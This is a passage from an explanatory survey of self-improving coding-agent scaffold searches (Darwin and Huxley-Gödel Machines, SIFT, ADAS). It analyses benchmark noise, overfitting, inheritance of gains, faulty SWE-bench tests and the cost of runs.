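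Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent performs through a command line. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and allowed every method five attempts per task. One method kept the original scaffold and made five independent attempts. Another, scaffold evolution, used the five attempts to revise one scaffold over five rounds, then made a final attempt with the result. A third revised the scaffold separately for each task. The table gives averages over the three models.

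| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original scaffold, five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Independent attempts did best in both columns, but neither comparison is quite fair to evolution. Without test results, the method has no scores to select by and keeps the last scaffold it wrote, so it isn't a full evolutionary search. With test results, the tests were used to pick a successful attempt from the five, which a user with a new problem couldn't do. Five rounds is also a very short search. And an evolved scaffold can help with thousands of other tasks without further search, while the five attempts have to be made again for every task.

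That last defence holds only if the scaffold works on new tasks. When Wang and colleagues evolved it on one set of tasks and tested it on another, its advantage did not carry over. They conclude that the gains on Terminal-Bench came largely from making many attempts.

In the same table, the score rose by only 4.1 points when a model had to choose among its own five attempts. If retries helped the DGM by a similar amount, they would explain a small part of its 30-point gain, and the better editing tools would probably explain much more. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a bare scaffold failed far more often than these later models, so it may have had more to gain from retries.

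Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, offer a way to divide a gain into parts. Let $S$ be the score on the tasks used for the search, $H_0$ the starting scaffold and $\hat{H}$ the evolved one. They also construct two others. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the starting scaffold with as much computing per task as the evolved one uses, for example through repeated attempts. $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$ is the evolved scaffold after the removal of any tricks that work only on that benchmark. The total gain, $S(\hat{H}) - S(H_0)$, is then the sum of three terms:

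$$O = S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}), \qquad T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0), \qquad G = S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$$

The gain from a search can be divided into detected overfitting, the gain that extra computing alone would have produced, and a remainder that may include real improvements to the design. For example, a search on SWE-bench with the small model Qwen3-4B gained 27.1 points. Overfitting and extra computing each accounted for about 6 points, leaving about 15.

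Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 21 of which showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%, but the proportions varied widely between benchmarks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, five searches with one method all reached a perfect score, and 98% of their gain was overfitting. In the five SWE-bench combinations that improved, an average of about 90% of the gain came from neither overfitting nor extra computing.

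This is somewhat encouraging for searches over coding agents. But in two of those five combinations, Ding and colleagues found no overfitting and no effect of extra computing, yet the evolved agent did worse than the starting agent on tasks outside the search. They therefore treat the remaining gain as an upper limit on useful improvement. Dividing up the gain also depends on an AI agent, with a human reviewer, recognising tricks and removing them without damaging anything else.

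### What the searches add to stronger models

By 2026, coding agents scored much higher before any search began. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites an earlier search, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that finished at 56.7% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. When Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of search with a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the starting agent already scored 68.3% with an unevolved scaffold.

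The next table orders several reported gains by starting score. Zhou and colleagues collected most of these figures in their survey. The last column shows each gain as a share of the tasks the agent had not yet solved.

| System | What it changes | Before | After | Share of unsolved tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The agent's code | 17.0% | 53.0% | 43% |
| DGM | The agent's code | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
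| HarnessFix | The scaffold, using records of failures | 45.3% | 57.3% | 22% |
| MGM | The agent's code | 68.3% | 78.3% | 32% |
| MemCoder | A memory of past code changes | 68.4% | 77.8% | 30% |
| Live-SWE-agent | Tools, which it writes during a task | 70.6% | 75.4% | 16% |
| SWE-Pruner | What the model reads | 70.6% | 72.0% | 5% |

The gain in points shrinks steadily as the starting score rises. This is partly because an agent that starts at 70% has only 30 points left to gain. As a share of the tasks left unsolved at the start, MGM's improvement is not much smaller than the DGM's. The comparison is rough because these systems used different models and often different subsets of SWE-bench Verified, and not all of them are evolutionary searches.

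With the most capable models, a search can yield no gain. Ding and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to run an agent and to revise its scaffold, and found no improvement on SWE-bench. The same set-up gained 48.6 points on a maths benchmark, but the whole gain was due to overfitting. It made a small gain on CREATE, a test of creative association, but extra computing could reproduce three quarters of it.

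Scaffolds have more room to help on harder tasks. Wang and colleagues got their best results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. They revised a well-engineered scaffold separately for each game and scored 80% higher than with repeated refinement under a fixed scaffold, at the same budget. That gain is relative, so it may be small in absolute terms if the baseline was low. The advantage was 11% on EdgeBench, another collection of games. Wang and colleagues point out that such games leave plenty of room for improvement, are unlike the model's training data and give detailed feedback as they are played, whereas a software test often reports only success or failure.

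Tasks can also be too hard for a search to help. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, evolved scaffolds for text-based games with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Average progress through the game rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI, where the player follows simple instructions, and by 33.0 on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, the search produced no improvement. The model played too badly to produce attempts the search could learn from, and rearranging its tools and prompts did not make up for that. The gains on BabyAI and Crafter were measured from a starting agent that was weaker than it needed to be, because the model could reason at length when rewriting the scaffold but not when playing.

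These results suggest that searches help most when a model can do some of what a task requires but often fails because it lacks suitable tools, memory or checks. As models improve, this stops being true of older benchmarks and becomes true of harder ones.

### SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI's audit

Most of these coding results depend on SWE-bench Verified, which has lost credibility since the DGM appeared. OpenAI, which assembled the benchmark in 2024, published an audit in February 2026 and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, the auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or roughly a sixth of the full set of 500. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

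Human reviewers had tried to remove this kind of unfair task in 2024. Many of the remaining faults became noticeable only once agents could solve most of the sound tasks, because faulty tasks then made up a large share of the failures.

The audit casts little doubt on the DGM's improvement from 20.0% to 50.0%, because the starting and final agents faced the same tests with the same model, and neither scored close to the level at which faulty tasks would dominate. The comparison with OpenHands is sound for the same reason. The audit casts more doubt on comparisons between recent systems. If a 60-task subset is typical of the whole, about ten of its tasks have faulty tests, while only three tasks separated MGM from the Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench. The lack of improvement with Claude Opus 4.8 is also harder to interpret, since some of the tasks it still failed may have been impossible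 to pass with correct code.

Faulty tests can also misdirect a search. When they reject an agent's correct repair, the log is misleading, and the next change to the scaffold may try to fix a weakness that doesn't exist. Starting scores on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual are low, so these newer benchmarks at least leave more room to improve.

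## Noise in the scores, and whether gains are inherited

Even when a benchmark's tests are sound, an agent's score is only an estimate, because other tasks, or a second attempt at the same ones, would usually give a different number. When a search builds on its highest scorers, it therefore matters whether those agents are as good as their scores and whether their offspring keep the advantage.

In the DGM, a child begins as an exact copy of its parent's code, so its true ability can fall short of its parent's score only if the score overstated the parent's ability or the edit that created the child did harm. An animal, by contrast, passes on only half of its genes, and it may have done well because of good food or good luck, which its young don't inherit.

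### How many tasks a score rests on

Zhang and colleagues test the DGM's agents in stages because running a full benchmark on every agent would cost too much. On SWE-bench, an agent that passes the 10-task editing check attempts another 50 tasks. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts 140 more, for a total of 200. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after seeing how much scores varied in preliminary runs. On Polyglot, an agent must solve over 40% of 10 tasks before it attempts the 50-task subset, which is the final testing stage during the search.

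The usual measure of the uncertainty in such a score is its standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all such tasks that the agent can solve and $n$ is the number it attempts. For an agent that can solve half, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 tasks, 6.5 with 60 and 3.5 with 200. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so this agent could score from 37% to 63% on 60 tasks.

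The 10-task stage is therefore a very rough filter. If those tasks are typical of Polyglot, an agent that can solve 30% of the benchmark has only a 15% chance of solving at least five of them, which it must do to continue. The 200-task stage is much more reliable, although its total includes the original 60 tasks. If an agent solved six of those by luck, its final score would still be 3 percentage points too high.

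The DGM gives its agents the same tasks at each stage, which makes comparisons between them somewhat less noisy. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and agent B solves 27. If they had attempted separate random batches, the standard error of this 5-point difference would be 9.1 points, because either agent might have drawn an easier batch. On identical tasks, an easy batch helps both. If A solves nine tasks that B fails, and B solves six that A fails, the standard error falls to 6.4 points, which is still larger than the difference.

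Using the same tasks throughout can also favor scaffolds that happen to suit those tasks. Their children inherit this fit and score well too, so the search appears to be making progress that may be worthless on other tasks. Repeating the test can expose a lucky run, but detecting this problem requires new tasks. In four of the settings that Ding and colleagues studied, the evolved scaffold did worse than the starting one on tasks outside the search.

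### Why the best score is usually too high

When scores are noisy, a search that picks the highest-scoring of many agents tends to pick one that was lucky as well as good. Suppose 40 agents can each solve 30% of tasks, and each attempts its own random batch of 50. The standard error of each score is 6.5 percentage points, and the best of the 40 will score about 44% on average. But that agent's expected score on a new batch is still 30%.

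The DGM's results suggest this kind of inflation. Its best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% on the full set of 225. The starting agent, which was not selected for a high score, stayed at about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not simply easier. The measured gain shrinks from 24 points to 16.5 on the full set. Even the full set includes the original 50 tasks. If the best agent again solved 19 of them, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%.

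A drop of 7.3 points is only slightly more than one standard error, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But a later system, SIFT, shows the same pattern. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that SIFT's score rose 22 points, from 16% to 38%, on the 50-task subset of Polyglot that guided its search. On the full benchmark, the best evolved agent scored 31.1%, only 11 points above the starting agent's 20.0%.

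SIFT adds a language model as a judge to reduce its reliance on noisy scores. The judge compares each new agent's code with that of up to 10 strong earlier agents, one at a time, without seeing any benchmark tasks or results. SIFT turns the wins and losses into a ranking and combines it with the ranking by benchmark score to choose parents. The judge may misjudge what makes a good agent, but a lucky benchmark run can't influence its comparisons. Until a new agent has its own score, SIFT uses its parent's, in effect assuming that the child has inherited all of its parent's measured ability.

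The DGM's three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which on 50 tasks fits results of 38%, 42% and 42%. The search reached similar scores each time, but that doesn't show whether they are too high, because choosing the best agent inflates the result in every run. Luck alone could produce similar scores, since the highest score in the example with 40 equal agents would typically vary by only about 3 points between runs. The runs also provide no evidence about whether good agents have good offspring.

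A better check is to repeat the search and test each winner on a much larger set of tasks. Fu and colleagues did this for SIFT with o3-mini, the model the DGM's agents had used on Polyglot tasks. Four searches produced agents that scored between 32.0% and 35.6% on the full benchmark. The full benchmark includes the tasks that guided the search, but those tasks make up less than a quarter of it.

### Scaffolds chosen from 90 answers

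Noise can exaggerate a gain, and it can also lead a search to choose a scaffold that is worse than a simple alternative. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this with questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. It compared ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate evolutionary search, with a baseline that uses no evolution. The baseline asks a language model for 50 scaffolds independently and keeps the one with the highest score.

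Each search ran every scaffold three times on the 30 questions from 2024, using a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, for a total of 90 answers per scaffold. The researchers then tested the winner of each search on the 2025 questions. Every winner's accuracy dropped by more than 10%. The 2025 questions may have been harder, but the accuracy of a hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes a majority vote dropped by only about 5%. That scaffold also did better on the 2025 questions than any of the winners.

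Gideoni and colleagues then ran the winners ten times on each question. The winners were less accurate on the 2024 questions than the searches had recorded. The questions were the same, so lucky runs had raised the original scores. With these more reliable measurements, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the baseline's in a single run, so there was no visible difference between the two.

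This comparison also bears on inheritance, because the baseline's scaffolds have no parents and can't build on earlier gains. The evolutionary searches could, but they did no better. Perhaps the scores were too noisy to show which scaffolds were worth building on, or perhaps the changes added little. A scaffold in this experiment could make at most 10 model calls per question, so the result may not apply to whole coding agents, which have many more parts to improve. Zhang and colleagues did not include a similar baseline for the DGM, in which the starting agent would produce 80 children and none of them would have children.

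Testing every scaffold thoroughly would be expensive. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of an AIME score to half a percentage point would take more than 60 runs per question and cost over 20 times as much as usual. They recommend an evaluation cascade, which tests all scaffolds briefly and then retests the top fifth with more repetitions. When they added this and a statistic that compares whole distributions of scores, the baseline found a scaffold that performed about as well as a majority vote among ten answers.

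For final results, they recommend at least 300 answers, which for AIME means running 30 questions ten times. This greatly reduces the effect of lucky runs, but a scaffold could still score well because it happens to suit those 30 questions. The DGM's 200-task stage guards against this better because it adds new tasks.

### How much of an advantage offspring inherit

Animal and plant breeders use a formula called the breeder's equation to predict how much of a selected advantage will appear in the next generation:

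$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is the average score of the chosen parents minus that of the whole population. $R$ is the average score of their offspring minus that of the original population. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the measured differences that parents pass on.

If the offspring are exact copies, only measurement error can reduce heritability:

$$h^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

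Suppose the agents in an archive solve 40% of tasks on average, and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 8 points. With 60 tasks, the standard error of each score is 6.3 points. Heritability is then $64/(64 + 39.7)$, or about 0.62, so about 62% of a measured advantage is real. An agent that scores 56% is 16 points above average, but probably only about 10 of those points are real. We would expect an exact copy to score about 50% on new tasks.

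| Tasks attempted | Standard error | Share of a measured advantage that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 21% |
| 60 | 6.3 points | 62% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 84% |

The 8-point spread is an assumption. If the agents' true abilities had a standard deviation of 4 points, only 29% of an advantage measured on 60 tasks would be real. The spread could be this small late in a search, when most agents share the same useful features and differ only in details. Differences in score may then be mostly luck, even on a test that was adequate for finding large early improvements.

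A real child also has a new edit. If edits lower the score by $m$ points on average, the equation becomes $R = h^2 S - m$. If $m$ is 4, the offspring of the agent that scored 56% would average about 46%. Earlier results suggest that the average edit lowers the score, since only about one in eight of Promptbreeder's ordinary rewrites beat their parents, and almost half of the DGM's new agents could no longer edit code. A search can still make progress if some edits are much better than average and the scores are accurate enough to identify them.

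If edits damage every agent equally, the next generation's average score falls, but better parents still have better children. Heritability falls only if edits tend to destroy whatever made the good parents good. For example, an agent might score well because of a well-designed editing tool, then break that tool while trying to improve it.

The model of working and faulty parts that Liu and colleagues used for the Mendel Gödel Machine helps to show how hard such damage can be to detect. If $d$ of an agent's $L$ parts are faulty and each task needs $k$ working parts, the chance of solving a task is

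$$P = \left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k$$

With 100 parts, 10 faults and five parts needed for each task, the agent solves 59% of tasks. Repairing one fault raises this to 62%, while breaking a working part lowers it to 56%. If one child has the repair, another has the new fault, and each attempts its own random batch of 60 tasks, the damaged child will score higher than the repaired one about one time in five.

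### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Even an accurate score would measure only how well an agent solves tasks, and a good problem solver may not produce good descendants. The DGM assumes that it will. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first version October 2025), Wang, Piękos and colleagues examined this assumption and designed a search that depends on it less. They call an agent's capacity to produce better agents its metaproductivity.

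To measure it, they examined the family trees that the DGM, SICA and their own Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) had produced. They found the highest score among each agent's descendants and calculated how strongly it correlated with the measure that each search uses to judge possible parents. That measure is the agent's own benchmark score in the DGM and SICA, and the success rate of the agent's whole clade in HGM. The weighted figures give more influence to agents with more test results.

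| Correlation with the best descendant's score | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM: agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM: success rate of the clade | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

All the correlations were positive, so agents with higher scores tended to have more successful descendants, but the correlation was fairly weak for the agent's own score. Wang and colleagues call this the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch.

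Some of the mismatch may be noise. If 62% of the variation in each set of scores were real, as in the example above, a perfect relationship between the true values would produce a measured correlation of only 0.62. A measured correlation of 0.44 would then suggest a true one of about 0.7. The correction is rough, but it shows that we can't tell from these figures whether an agent was poor at producing descendants or its own score was too high.

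The highest score among an agent's descendants is also an imperfect measure of its potential. An agent with many descendants has more chances at a lucky score, and the definition doesn't require a minimum number of tests. This matters especially for HGM, which creates more descendants in clades that are already doing well.

#### The clade measure

Wang and colleagues define clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, as the expected quality of the best agent in a clade when the search ends. They prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to implement Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that every self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget while searching for proofs uses none. In a real search the true CMP is unknown, so the theorem doesn't show that HGM makes optimal choices.

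HGM estimates CMP by pooling all the test results in a clade:

$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a) + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)}$$

The two counts are the tasks that agent $a$ and its descendants have solved and failed. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by its daughters' milk yield. An agent with a mediocre score can become a preferred parent if its children do well, while one that scored high by luck loses its advantage as its children's results come in. Pooling results also reduces noise because a clade usually has many more of them than a single agent.

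The estimate is an average, but CMP depends on the best agent in the clade. HGM partly makes up for this by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

A clade's success rate would correlate with its best member's score if both were calculated from the same results. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded the agent's own results and the whole branch that contained its best descendant. The correlations in the table show how well an agent's other branches predict its best one. This is reasonable evidence that related agents share something useful, but the weighted and unweighted figures differ so much that it is hard to say how much better the clade measure is. On SWE-bench, the unweighted correlation was only slightly higher than SICA's.

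#### Choosing what to create and what to test

The DGM tests each new agent on a batch of tasks before moving on. After every result, HGM either creates another agent or runs one more task with an existing one. It creates an agent whenever $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, or roughly 15 tests per agent. The DGM would test about 13 agents in 800 tests if each attempted 60 tasks.

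To choose a parent, HGM uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance options that look good against options that have had little testing. For every agent, the program draws a random number from a beta distribution, which here represents the plausible success rates of the agent's clade:

$$x_a \sim \text{Beta}\left(\tau(1 + n^C_{\text{success}}(a)),\ \tau(1 + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a))\right)$$

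The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw even if its average is low. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and grows during the search. As $\tau$ grows, all the distributions narrow and the choice depends more on the averages.

Suppose one clade has solved 36 of 60 tasks, and a new agent without descendants has solved two of four. At the start of the search, the new agent would get the higher draw about a third of the time. When only a tenth of the budget remains, this falls to about 7%. HGM also uses this kind of draw to decide which agent to test next, but bases it on each agent's own results rather than its clade's.

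At the end, the program ranks agents by a chosen percentile of the plausible range for each agent's true success rate. A low percentile protects against inflated scores from agents with few tests. At the fifth percentile, an agent that solved 120 of 200 tasks would have a value of about 54%, and would rank above one that solved three of four, whose value would be about 34% despite its higher raw score.

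Testing agents on different numbers of tasks can make their scores misleading. HGM runs many tests at once, and agents usually finish easy tasks sooner, so the earliest results are too favourable. Wang and colleagues saw many agents solve their first ten tasks and then do much worse, although the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests. Fu and colleagues criticise HGM for drawing tasks at random, because an agent can get a high score by drawing easy ones. SIFT gives every agent the same subset of tasks, which makes scores easier to compare but allows the search to adapt to those tasks.

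#### What HGM achieved

Wang and colleagues gave the three searches the same starting agent and up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 modified the agents and GPT-5 mini ran them. On Polyglot, a large Qwen3-Coder model modified the agents and a smaller one worked on the tasks.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
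| Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |

HGM scored highest on both benchmarks and used less than half as much processor time as the DGM. But its lead over the DGM on SWE-bench was only two tasks. The Polyglot percentages all fit a set of 59 tasks, which would make its lead there two tasks as well. SICA began to fail repeatedly on SWE-bench after 360 tests because its input had become too long for the model, so its result comes from less than half a run. HGM also differs from the DGM in how it allocates tests and picks its final agent, so we can't tell from these results how much the clade measure contributed.

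A larger experiment used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, and the score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the evolved agent on SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the 93 tasks that the two sets share. On the remaining 207 tasks, the starting agent scored 34.8% and the evolved agent 40.1%. The gain was 8.2 points on the tasks used for the search and 5.3 points on new ones, which suggests that most of the improvement was real.

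The paper describes the agent's design as "human-level". With GPT-5 mini, the agent solved about one more of the 207 new tasks than SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, did with the same model. With GPT-5, it slightly outscored the best verified entry on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard, but that entry used Claude 4 Sonnet, so the models differed as well as the scaffolds.

### How to measure heritability directly

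None of these studies measures heritability directly. The correlations from the HGM experiments come closest, but they compare each agent with its single best descendant, which may be many generations away and came from a search that favoured some families over others. To estimate heritability, breeders normally compare parents with the average of their immediate offspring.

A suitable experiment could take 20 agents from one archive, chosen to cover the full range of scores, and proceed as follows.

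1. Test all 20 on 100 tasks that played no part in the search.
2. Have each agent produce children by the usual procedure until it has five that work, and record how many attempts fail.
3. Test the children on another 100 new tasks, along with an unedited copy of each parent.
4. Plot the average score of each parent's children against the parent's score from the first step.

The slope of a line fitted to these points would estimate heritability. If parents whose scores differ by 10 have children whose scores differ by 6 on average, the slope is 0.6. Testing parents and children on different tasks ensures that a scaffold's fit to one set of tasks doesn't look like inherited ability.

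The unedited copies would show why children can lose their parents' advantage. If the copies regress towards the average as much as the children do, the parents' scores were inaccurate. If the copies keep more of the advantage, the edits are destroying some of it. A gap between the copies' and children's scores that is constant across parents would show how much the average edit helps or harms.

Repeating the experiment with one fixed agent making all the edits would also test the DGM's assumption that better agents are better at modifying themselves. If the assumption holds, better agents' children should have a larger advantage when the parents edit themselves than when the fixed agent edits them.

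Without this repetition, the experiment would require about 14,000 task attempts, compared with 8,000 in HGM's largest search.

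## What a generation costs in money and time

An experiment to measure heritability would need about 14,000 task attempts, plus the edits that produce the offspring. At the prices Zhang and colleagues paid, the attempts alone would cost about $82,000 on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or $1,200 on Polyglot with o3-mini. Costs as high as the SWE-bench figure help explain why so many results in this field come from a single run. They also limit how many variants a search can try and how thoroughly it can test each one.

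### Making a variant and scoring it

Scoring a new variant normally costs far more than writing it. Writing one usually takes a few model calls or one coding job, while scoring it means running it on dozens of tasks, each of which may need many calls.

Fu and colleagues measured the money and processor time used by SIFT, the search that uses a language model to judge new agents. On Polyglot, producing an agent with GPT-5 mini cost about 12 cents. Testing it on 50 tasks with o3-mini cost $6, or 50 times as much, and took 14 times as much processor time. The imbalance was smaller in a 20-generation Polyglot run of Group-Evolving Agents (GEA) by Yan and colleagues, where attempts at benchmark tasks used 91% of the tokens, editing the agents used 8%, and diagnosing their failures used 0.2%.

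A rough count for Promptbreeder is similar. Fernando and colleagues score each bundle on 100 questions, and each answer takes two calls because the model applies the two task-prompts in turn. Scoring all 50 bundles takes 50 × 100 × 2 = 10,000 calls. If the winners keep their old scores and only the 25 changed copies need testing, a generation takes 5,000. Writing those copies takes only a few dozen calls. A run of 20 to 30 generations would take 100,000 to 300,000 calls.

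An ADAS run cost about $500 on the ARC puzzles and $300 on each of the other question sets. Hu and colleagues report that most of this went to running the new agents rather than designing them. To solve one puzzle, for example, the best ARC agent can make 41 model calls to write five drafts, collect four pieces of feedback on each, revise each draft three times and make a final decision. Its validation score is based on 100 answers, so scoring it could take 4,100 calls.

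Some of the $500 paid for tests that the search didn't need. Hu and colleagues also tested every ARC agent on 60 separate puzzles, five times each, to chart the search's progress, which added 300 answers per agent to the 100 that guided the search. Someone who only wanted a good agent could test just the final few agents on new puzzles.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's bill

One DGM run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. It produced 80 new agents, or about one every four hours, at about $275 each. The program worked on two at a time, so each agent took about eight hours to create and test.

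Zhang and colleagues estimate that running 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs $350, or nearly $6 per task. About 41 of the 80 agents passed the first check and attempted 60 tasks, which would cost about $14,000 in total. If an agent's edit to its own repository costs as much as a typical benchmark task, all 80 edits would cost less than $500. The remaining costs would include testing the agents that failed the first check and running 140 extra tasks on each of the strongest agents, which would add about $800 for each of those strongest agents. Evolved agents also tend to cost more to run.

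For the version where the original agent made every change, the same calculation gives $9,100 for testing 26 agents, out of a total of about $10,000.

Running 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost only $5, 70 times less per task than on SWE-bench, because both the model and the tasks are different. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the edits, and if each edit cost around $6, writing an agent cost at least as much as scoring it. A search that writes agents with an expensive model and tests them with a cheap one can therefore spend much of its budget on writing.

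### When a search repays its cost

A search is paid for once, while the agent it produces may answer questions for years. El and colleagues asked how many questions an automatically designed agent must answer before its cost per correct answer, including the search, falls below that of a human-designed agent.

Let $C_0$ be the cost of the search, $c$ the cost of running the new agent on one question and $a$ its accuracy. The human-designed agent has running cost $c_h$ and accuracy $a_h$. After $n$ questions, the new agent has cost $C_0 + nc$ and produced $na$ correct answers. Setting its cost per correct answer equal to $c_h/a_h$ gives the break-even point:

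$$n^* = \frac{C_0}{c_h\frac{a}{a_h} - c}$$

The denominator is positive only if the search raises accuracy by a larger factor than it raises the running cost. Suppose a human-designed agent answers 60% of questions correctly at 1 cent each, and a $30 search finds one that answers 75% correctly at 1.1 cents each. The new agent breaks even after 20,000 questions. At 1.25 cents per question it would never break even, because it would cost 25% more to run and give 25% more correct answers.

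In El and colleagues' experiments, the search recovered its cost only on DROP, the reading test, and MMLU, the test of many subjects, and only when the meta agent ignored the designs it had already produced. Break-even then came after about 15,000 questions. The search never recovered its cost on the maths and science questions. Accuracy had improved most on maths, so running costs there must have risen by a larger factor than accuracy. On average, the agents designed with the full archive in view were the most expensive to run.

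This test is rather strict because it gives a correct answer no value beyond the cost of producing it. El and colleagues note that it suits tasks where a reliable check can pick out the correct answers, so a user can keep paying for attempts. In many other tasks, a wrong answer is expensive. If each additional correct answer in the example were worth $1, the agent that costs 1.25 cents per question would repay the $30 search after about 200 questions.

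Whether $22,000 is expensive also depends on the alternative. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies pay expert engineers to build the leading coding agents, and that leaderboards don't show this expense. The search may be cheap compared with the salaries of a team building an agent from nothing. But OpenHands, which anyone can download, already matched the DGM's best agent on SWE-bench with the same model, so for someone who could use it, the search would have added cost without improving accuracy.

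### Cheaper scoring

Scoring usually accounts for most of the spending, so the simplest way to save money is to stop testing bad agents early. At the DGM's prices, an agent that fails the first 10 SWE-bench tasks costs at most $58 to test, compared with $350 for all 60. Stopping early saved about $11,000 on the 39 agents that failed. SIFT uses a shorter first stage of four tasks.

SIFT also saves time by creating and testing agents in parallel. The DGM scores an agent before using it as a parent, whereas SIFT may start changing a new agent while its tests are still running. Until the scores arrive, the judge's comparisons help guide the search. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents in total, while the test costs $6. However, SIFT may build several descendants from an agent that later scores poorly.

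The table compares the reported cost of several searches.

| Search | New variants | Cost of the run | Cost per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS on ARC | 25 | $500 | $20 |
| ADAS on another question set | 30 | $300 | $10 |
| DGM on SWE-bench | 80 | $22,000 | $275 |
| SIFT on Polyglot, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 | $34 | $1.14 |
| SIFT on Polyglot, o3-mini | 20 | $87 | $4.34 |

Most of the difference between the DGM and SIFT comes from the models and tasks, so these figures can't show how much SIFT's method saves. (The figures for SIFT with o3-mini are also uncertain, because the paper's text describes a search of 30 steps that cost $150 and took under five hours, while its table lists 20 steps, $87 and 2.1 hours.)

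With the same coding model on Polyglot, SIFT reached 31.1% using 224 hours of processor time, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5% using 347 hours. SIFT therefore needed about a third less processor time for practically the same result. Fu and colleagues put the DGM's processor time at about ten times SIFT's. Across five runs, most of SIFT's speed-up came from creating and testing agents in parallel, and a smaller amount came from the judge's guidance.

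The judge may be more useful for choosing the final agent. In a search on Terminal-Bench, the agent with the highest score solved 19 of the 50 tasks used for the search, and the judge's choice solved 18. Fu and colleagues then ran both three times on all 89 tasks. The judge's choice averaged 36.7%, compared with 28.1% for the highest scorer and 29.2% for the starting agent. The judge had identified that the highest scorer's main new feature, a check of its own work, was off by default. This is only one search, but it shows how reading the code can reveal faults that are not apparent from a noisy score.

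How well a judge ranks agents depends on what it reads and how capable its model is. On Polyglot, its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the agents' actual scores when it read complete files, but at only 0.40 when it read lists of changes. Reading complete files cost only slightly more, at 1.1 cents per comparison instead of 0.8. On Terminal-Bench, the weaker GPT-5 ranked agents about as well overall as GPT-5.4 did, but it ordered the best five no better than chance. The judges in SIFT's strongest runs were also more capable than the coding models, so these savings depend on having a better model available.

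The Red Queen Gödel Machine (Fu and colleagues, 2026) evolves a reviewer agent together with the coding agent. The reviewer assesses the work on each Polyglot task before the full evaluation. As it improves, it could keep up with increasingly capable coding agents, but its assessments from different rounds also become harder to compare, so the search still needs a fixed test.

Population-centered evolution (PCE) compares the records of many agents before proposing a change. In Yan and colleagues' main runs, it used 36% fewer tokens than GEA on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, although its agents attempted slightly more tasks. The researchers break down the savings in a longer Polyglot experiment of 20 generations.

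| Millions of tokens | GEA | PCE |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting benchmark tasks | 2,548 | 511 |
| Editing the agents | 233 | 24 |
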